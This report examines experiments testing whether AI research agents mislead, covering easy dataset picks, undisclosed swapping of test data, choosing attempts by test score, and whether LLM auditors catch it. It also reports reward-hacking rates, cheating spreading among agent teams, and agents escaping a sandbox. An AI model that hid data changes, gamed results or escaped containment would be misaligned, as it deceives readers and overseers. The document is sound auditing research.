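Researchers can make a method look good by testing it on easy data. To see whether the systems would do this, Luo and colleagues prepared 20 datasets of increasing difficulty and had the systems pick four. They gave the datasets meaningless names and listed them in a new random order each time. Each name had an invented "best known" score beside it, which was lower for harder datasets.

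Agent Laboratory did not choose datasets by difficulty. In 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, it picked the first four datasets on the list. A random choice of four datasets from the 20 would do this about once in 4,845 runs. Removing the best known scores made little difference.

The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets. With the scores visible, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five groups, compared with 18% without them. But it made these choices before running any experiments, so it couldn't have picked datasets to fit results it already had. It may have treated a high score as a sign of a good dataset. Whatever the reason, a reader would be misled, because a method that does well on four easy datasets may fail on hard ones. Only 350 of the 1,000 idea files named their datasets, so the preference might differ in the rest.

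### Perfect scores on faulty labels

The next experiment tested for data leakage, where a method learns from the test data. The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so some rows the rule accepts were labelled "reject" and vice versa. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would then score 80% or 70% on the full test set. A clearly higher score would suggest that the method had seen the flipped labels.

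Luo and colleagues ran each system 20 times and found no sign that either had looked at the test data. But six runs exceeded the limit because the systems had changed the data.

Agent Laboratory went over the limit once, scoring 71% when the limit was 70%, after using only part of the dataset. This could easily be luck, because on 500 rows, for example, even a perfect method's score would vary by about two percentage points. In another run it replaced the dataset with one it made up, and logged faster training or prototyping as the reason. It reported neither change in its papers.

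The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in five runs, scoring 100% in three of them. Nobody could get 100% on the supplied test set without seeing the flipped labels, so these scores probably came from synthetic data with no flipped labels. Its papers sometimes omitted the fact that it had cut down or replaced the data. A reader would conclude that the method had solved the benchmark, although the system had never tested it on that benchmark.

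*Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, 2026) reports that the computational biologist Thomas Burger sees less risk when AI output is an idea that an experiment will later test than when it replaces measurements. A bad idea will probably fail its test, but invented data are part of the test and can let a false hypothesis pass.

The evidence that neither system used the test data is weaker than it looks. Guessing would score about 50%, and nine of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored below 60%. If a method used test labels to improve from 50% to 59%, it would still be far below the limit, so this experiment would not detect it.

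### Choosing what to measure

Researchers can also mislead by reporting only the measure on which they did best. Luo and colleagues invented two equally reasonable measures for their task. Shape-weighted accuracy weights each row by the number of different shapes it contains, and colour-weighted accuracy does the same for colours. Suppose a method is right on a row with four shapes and one colour but wrong on a row with one shape and four colours. Its shape-weighted accuracy is 4/5 (80%), and its colour-weighted accuracy is 1/5 (20%).

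The researchers could make either measure look worse by flipping labels on rows with many shapes or many colours. If the systems were choosing whichever measure looked better, their choice should have changed with the labels.

Which measure Agent Laboratory reported depended mostly on the order in which the instructions listed them. When the shape measure came first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the less flattering one. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The other three runs left out the colour measure, and in all three that measure looked worse. This fits selective reporting, but omitting colour in three of the ten runs where it looked worse and none of the ten where it looked better would happen by chance about one time in five.

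The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs, and instead used others, such as training loss or measures of its own. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system misused measures deliberately. But if a system doesn't use the measure it was given, its results can't be compared with anyone else's.

### Swapping the test scores

The clearest fault was that both systems let test scores influence which attempt they reported. This exposes the reported score to the selection effect.

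Normally, it is hard to tell whether a system chose an attempt for its test score, because good attempts tend to do well on all the data. Luo and colleagues separated the two by taking five finished attempts from the same project and reversing their test scores. With invented numbers, the five might look like this:

| Attempt | Validation score | Original test score | Swapped test score |
|---|---|---|---|
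| 1 | 90% | 89% | 69% |
| 2 | 85% | 84% | 74% |
| 3 | 80% | 79% | 79% |
| 4 | 75% | 74% | 84% |
| 5 | 70% | 69% | 89% |

The training and validation scores stayed the same. A reward function that ignored test scores would therefore choose each attempt about as often after the swap as before. The researchers did this for 20 projects, with ten trials each:

| Attempt chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, swapped | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, swapped |
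|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best validation) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst validation) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 never chose the fifth attempt when that attempt's test score was low, but chose it about half the time when the score was high. Agent Laboratory's choices also changed clearly, though by less. The 200 trials for each system came from only 20 projects, so they contain less information than 200 separate projects would, but the change in The AI Scientist v2's choices is too large for this to matter much.

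A method that scores 90% on validation and 69% on the test may have a bug, so a careful researcher would hesitate to report it and would investigate the first attempt. The possibility of a bug doesn't justify reporting the fifth attempt instead.

The experiment shows that test scores influenced the choice, but not how much this inflated the scores in real papers. Choosing the best of five attempts would add little to the score on the full 10,000 test rows, but it would add more if the system also reduced its test data, as both systems sometimes did.

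The simplest remedy is to keep the test labels where the system can't read them, and to calculate the test score only after the system has committed to one attempt.

### What an auditor can find

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could catch these faults. For each of the four, they collected 200 projects from the two systems, half of them with the fault. Some faults were rare or absent, so the researchers inserted them by hand, for example by changing the code to train on test data and editing the logs to match. The auditor was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions for the particular fault it was looking for. It first saw only the paper, and then the paper together with the logs and the code:

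| Fault | Accuracy, paper only | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faults found, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection on test results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

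False alarms are the share of faultless projects in which the auditor reported a fault. Since half the projects had the fault, guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper alone was therefore almost useless to this auditor. This makes sense because a paper that reports one good result looks the same whether the system made one attempt or fifty, while the log shows every attempt.

At 74% accuracy, the auditor still misses many faults and raises many false alarms. Suppose 100 of a journal's 1,000 submissions have a particular fault. At its overall rates, the auditor would catch 78 of them but also flag 270 of the 900 papers without the fault, so more than three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. If it checked for all four faults and the checks made their mistakes independently, about 77% of papers with no faults would get at least one false alarm.

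An auditor like this could help an editor decide which papers to examine first, but it shouldn't be the reason for rejecting one. It was worst at detecting selection on test results, the fault that both systems had. The leakage figures may also be too optimistic, since a fault inserted by hand can be easier to spot than one that arose naturally. However, the auditor was a 2025 model, and newer ones may do better.

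Other organisations that search agents' records for cheating can also miss cases. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to read all of an agent's reasoning and actions, and treats the counts as lower bounds. NIST, the American standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its software flagged, but warns that others may have gone undetected.

Ordinary code could catch some of these faults more reliably than a language model, for example by comparing the number of rows in the test with the number supplied, or by counting the attempts in the log. Another option is to plant a trap, such as a file of answers that isn't needed for an honest study. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) similarly builds detectable opportunities to cheat into programming tasks, because human inspection and language-model judges can both be unreliable.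 Traps and row counts are validity checks, like the ones that caught cognitive models copying people's choices, and they can only catch faults that somebody has thought of.

### Who could ask for the record

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the complete logs and code for any paper from such a system, and that developers release them too. Journals and conferences can enforce this by refusing to publish. But Google's ERA paper shows that referees don't always get what they ask for, and a company that announces results on its own website doesn't have to satisfy any referees. Funders and employers could make the same demand before they pay for or rely on a study.

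A complete log of one run may also leave out important evidence. Someone could run a system 20 times, submit the paper with the best result and attach the full log of only that run. The log would be accurate but would omit the other 19 runs. To prevent this, researchers could register a study before starting it, or the company that provides the system could keep a dated list of runs that an editor could ask to see.

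The record is also useful only if the agent hasn't tampered with it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases of agents misbehaving and was compiled by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. It includes 25 cases that combine overreach with deception, and five in which the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent in these cases effectively erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. However, the collection covers only the incidents METR knew about, and storing logs where the agent can't edit them would be safer.

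Logs often contain the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites Kunvar Thaman's finding that in 72% of cheating episodes, the agent's written reasoning included a rationale for the cheat, often presenting it as legitimate problem-solving. An auditor who read only the reasoning could be persuaded that the cheat was legitimate, and in the other 28% of episodes would find no rationale. The code and data files are better evidence of what happened.

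### Cheating by newer agents

Luo and colleagues tested systems built on the language models of 2025. For newer models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat. In December 2026, its rates for 20 models ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These tests use ordinary computer tasks, not research. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was still using. The estimates are also imprecise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from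 1.2% to 7.8%.

A low rate on this test doesn't mean that a model would report its data and failed attempts honestly. Agent Laboratory chose the first four datasets on a list and wrote up the attempt with the best test score, and neither would necessarily count as cheating under Gray Swan's definition. Even if an agent cheated in only 0.8% of independent runs, a project with 100 runs would have a 55% chance of containing at least one cheat.

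When agents work in teams, cheating can also spread, because they can read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

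Rejecting the cheat helped little, as most agents copied it even when it was labelled as rejected. Cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new task with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

A shared log can therefore spread the behaviour it is supposed to expose. One solution would be to keep a complete log for auditors and a separate one for the agents that leaves out any attempt known to involve cheating.

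### What the systems propose

An audit of the record can show whether a system tested its hypothesis fairly, but not whether the hypothesis was worth testing or which alternatives the system never considered. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge AI-written hypotheses about the scientists' own research. They extracted the research question, but not the answer, from each of 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, and had 26 language models propose hypotheses. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Each set covered one hypothesis's novelty, its feasibility, how likely it was to be true and whether the scientist would pursue it.

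The models very rarely proposed that something has no effect. Only 0.8% of the papers had such a null hypothesis, but nearly all the models proposed one even less often, for fewer than 0.4% of the papers. When the researchers had proposed one, none of the models did in 90.6% of cases. In one example, researchers expected that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months would not change how much they disliked the other party. GPT-4o predicted that showing people more opposing views would reduce the dislike.

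The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models, because the authors may already have had preliminary results when they chose a hypothesis. But the gap remained when the models could read the paper's introduction or search the web.

A short program can contain null hypotheses without stating them. The free-fall program left out mass, which implies that mass has no effect. A system that rarely considers null hypotheses may keep adding inputs and terms to its programs. If it also reports whichever attempt looks best, a study that correctly found no effect has little chance of becoming a paper.

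Systems that run a whole study also need a way to reject weak ideas, and language models are not yet good at this. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same rating instructions as the scientists. The correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35, so the models' ratings accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists'. The models scored almost everything somewhat above the middle, while the scientists often gave weak ideas very low scores. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely helped.

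The two models that compared AI-written hypotheses with the authors' own rated the AI-written ones as more novel. On a nine-point scale, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI's hypotheses an average of 6.67 and the authors' 4.36. The scientists rated only the AI's hypotheses, so their survey can't show that Gemini was wrong, but it doesn't support Gemini's ratings either. A system that uses such a judge to select its own ideas will probably overrate them.

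The scientists are not a perfect standard. They knew that AI had written the hypotheses, and they were more willing to pursue ones that resembled their own. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue any of the hypotheses, even though they didn't rate them significantly lower in quality. Human reviewers also often disagree. At 46 conferences, two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time. A fairly small language model trained on the scientists' ratings correctly predicted 69% of the time which of two biology hypotheses a scientist would find more novel. This suggests that better automated judges are possible, but this one learned which hypotheses scientists currently like, and those may not turn out to be true.

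The survey also tested general-purpose models that had one chance to answer. A system that refines its ideas over several rounds may do better. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), experts rated 88% of such a system's hypotheses about persuasion as moderately or strongly novel, and 76% of their assessments recommended pursuing the hypothesis. Some experts who didn't recommend pursuing a hypothesis found it too obvious. These ratings suggest that the system can propose ideas worth testing, but they don't show how many are true.

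### Running code that nobody has read

A system that runs a whole study executes thousands of lines of code that no person has checked. The code might delete files, spend money or contact other computers, either because of a bug or because the agent is looking for a shortcut. Faisal reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from an offline test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents also took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

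The usual precaution is to give the code only the permissions it needs. It can run on an isolated machine with no passwords, no internet access by default, and limits on time and spending. Restricting permissions also makes the results more trustworthy if it prevents the system from changing the original data or using the test labels to select results. Isolation can fail, as the July attack showed, so someone also needs to monitor the system and be able to stop it.

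The risks are greater when the code controls laboratory equipment or the subject is dangerous. A system could order an unsafe experiment without recognising the hazard, or somebody could use it to look for harmful substances. Research that could either help or harm people is called dual-use. Gray Swan tests how well models' safeguards withstand people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons, and Faisal reports that the safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so laboratories can't rely on the model to refuse dangerous requests. A qualified person should approve hazardous experiments before they begin, as many laboratories already require for human researchers.

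Logs of dual-use research may contain dangerous details that the paper leaves out, which also complicates the case for publishing complete logs. A journal could instead have an auditor with the right expertise read the record in confidence.
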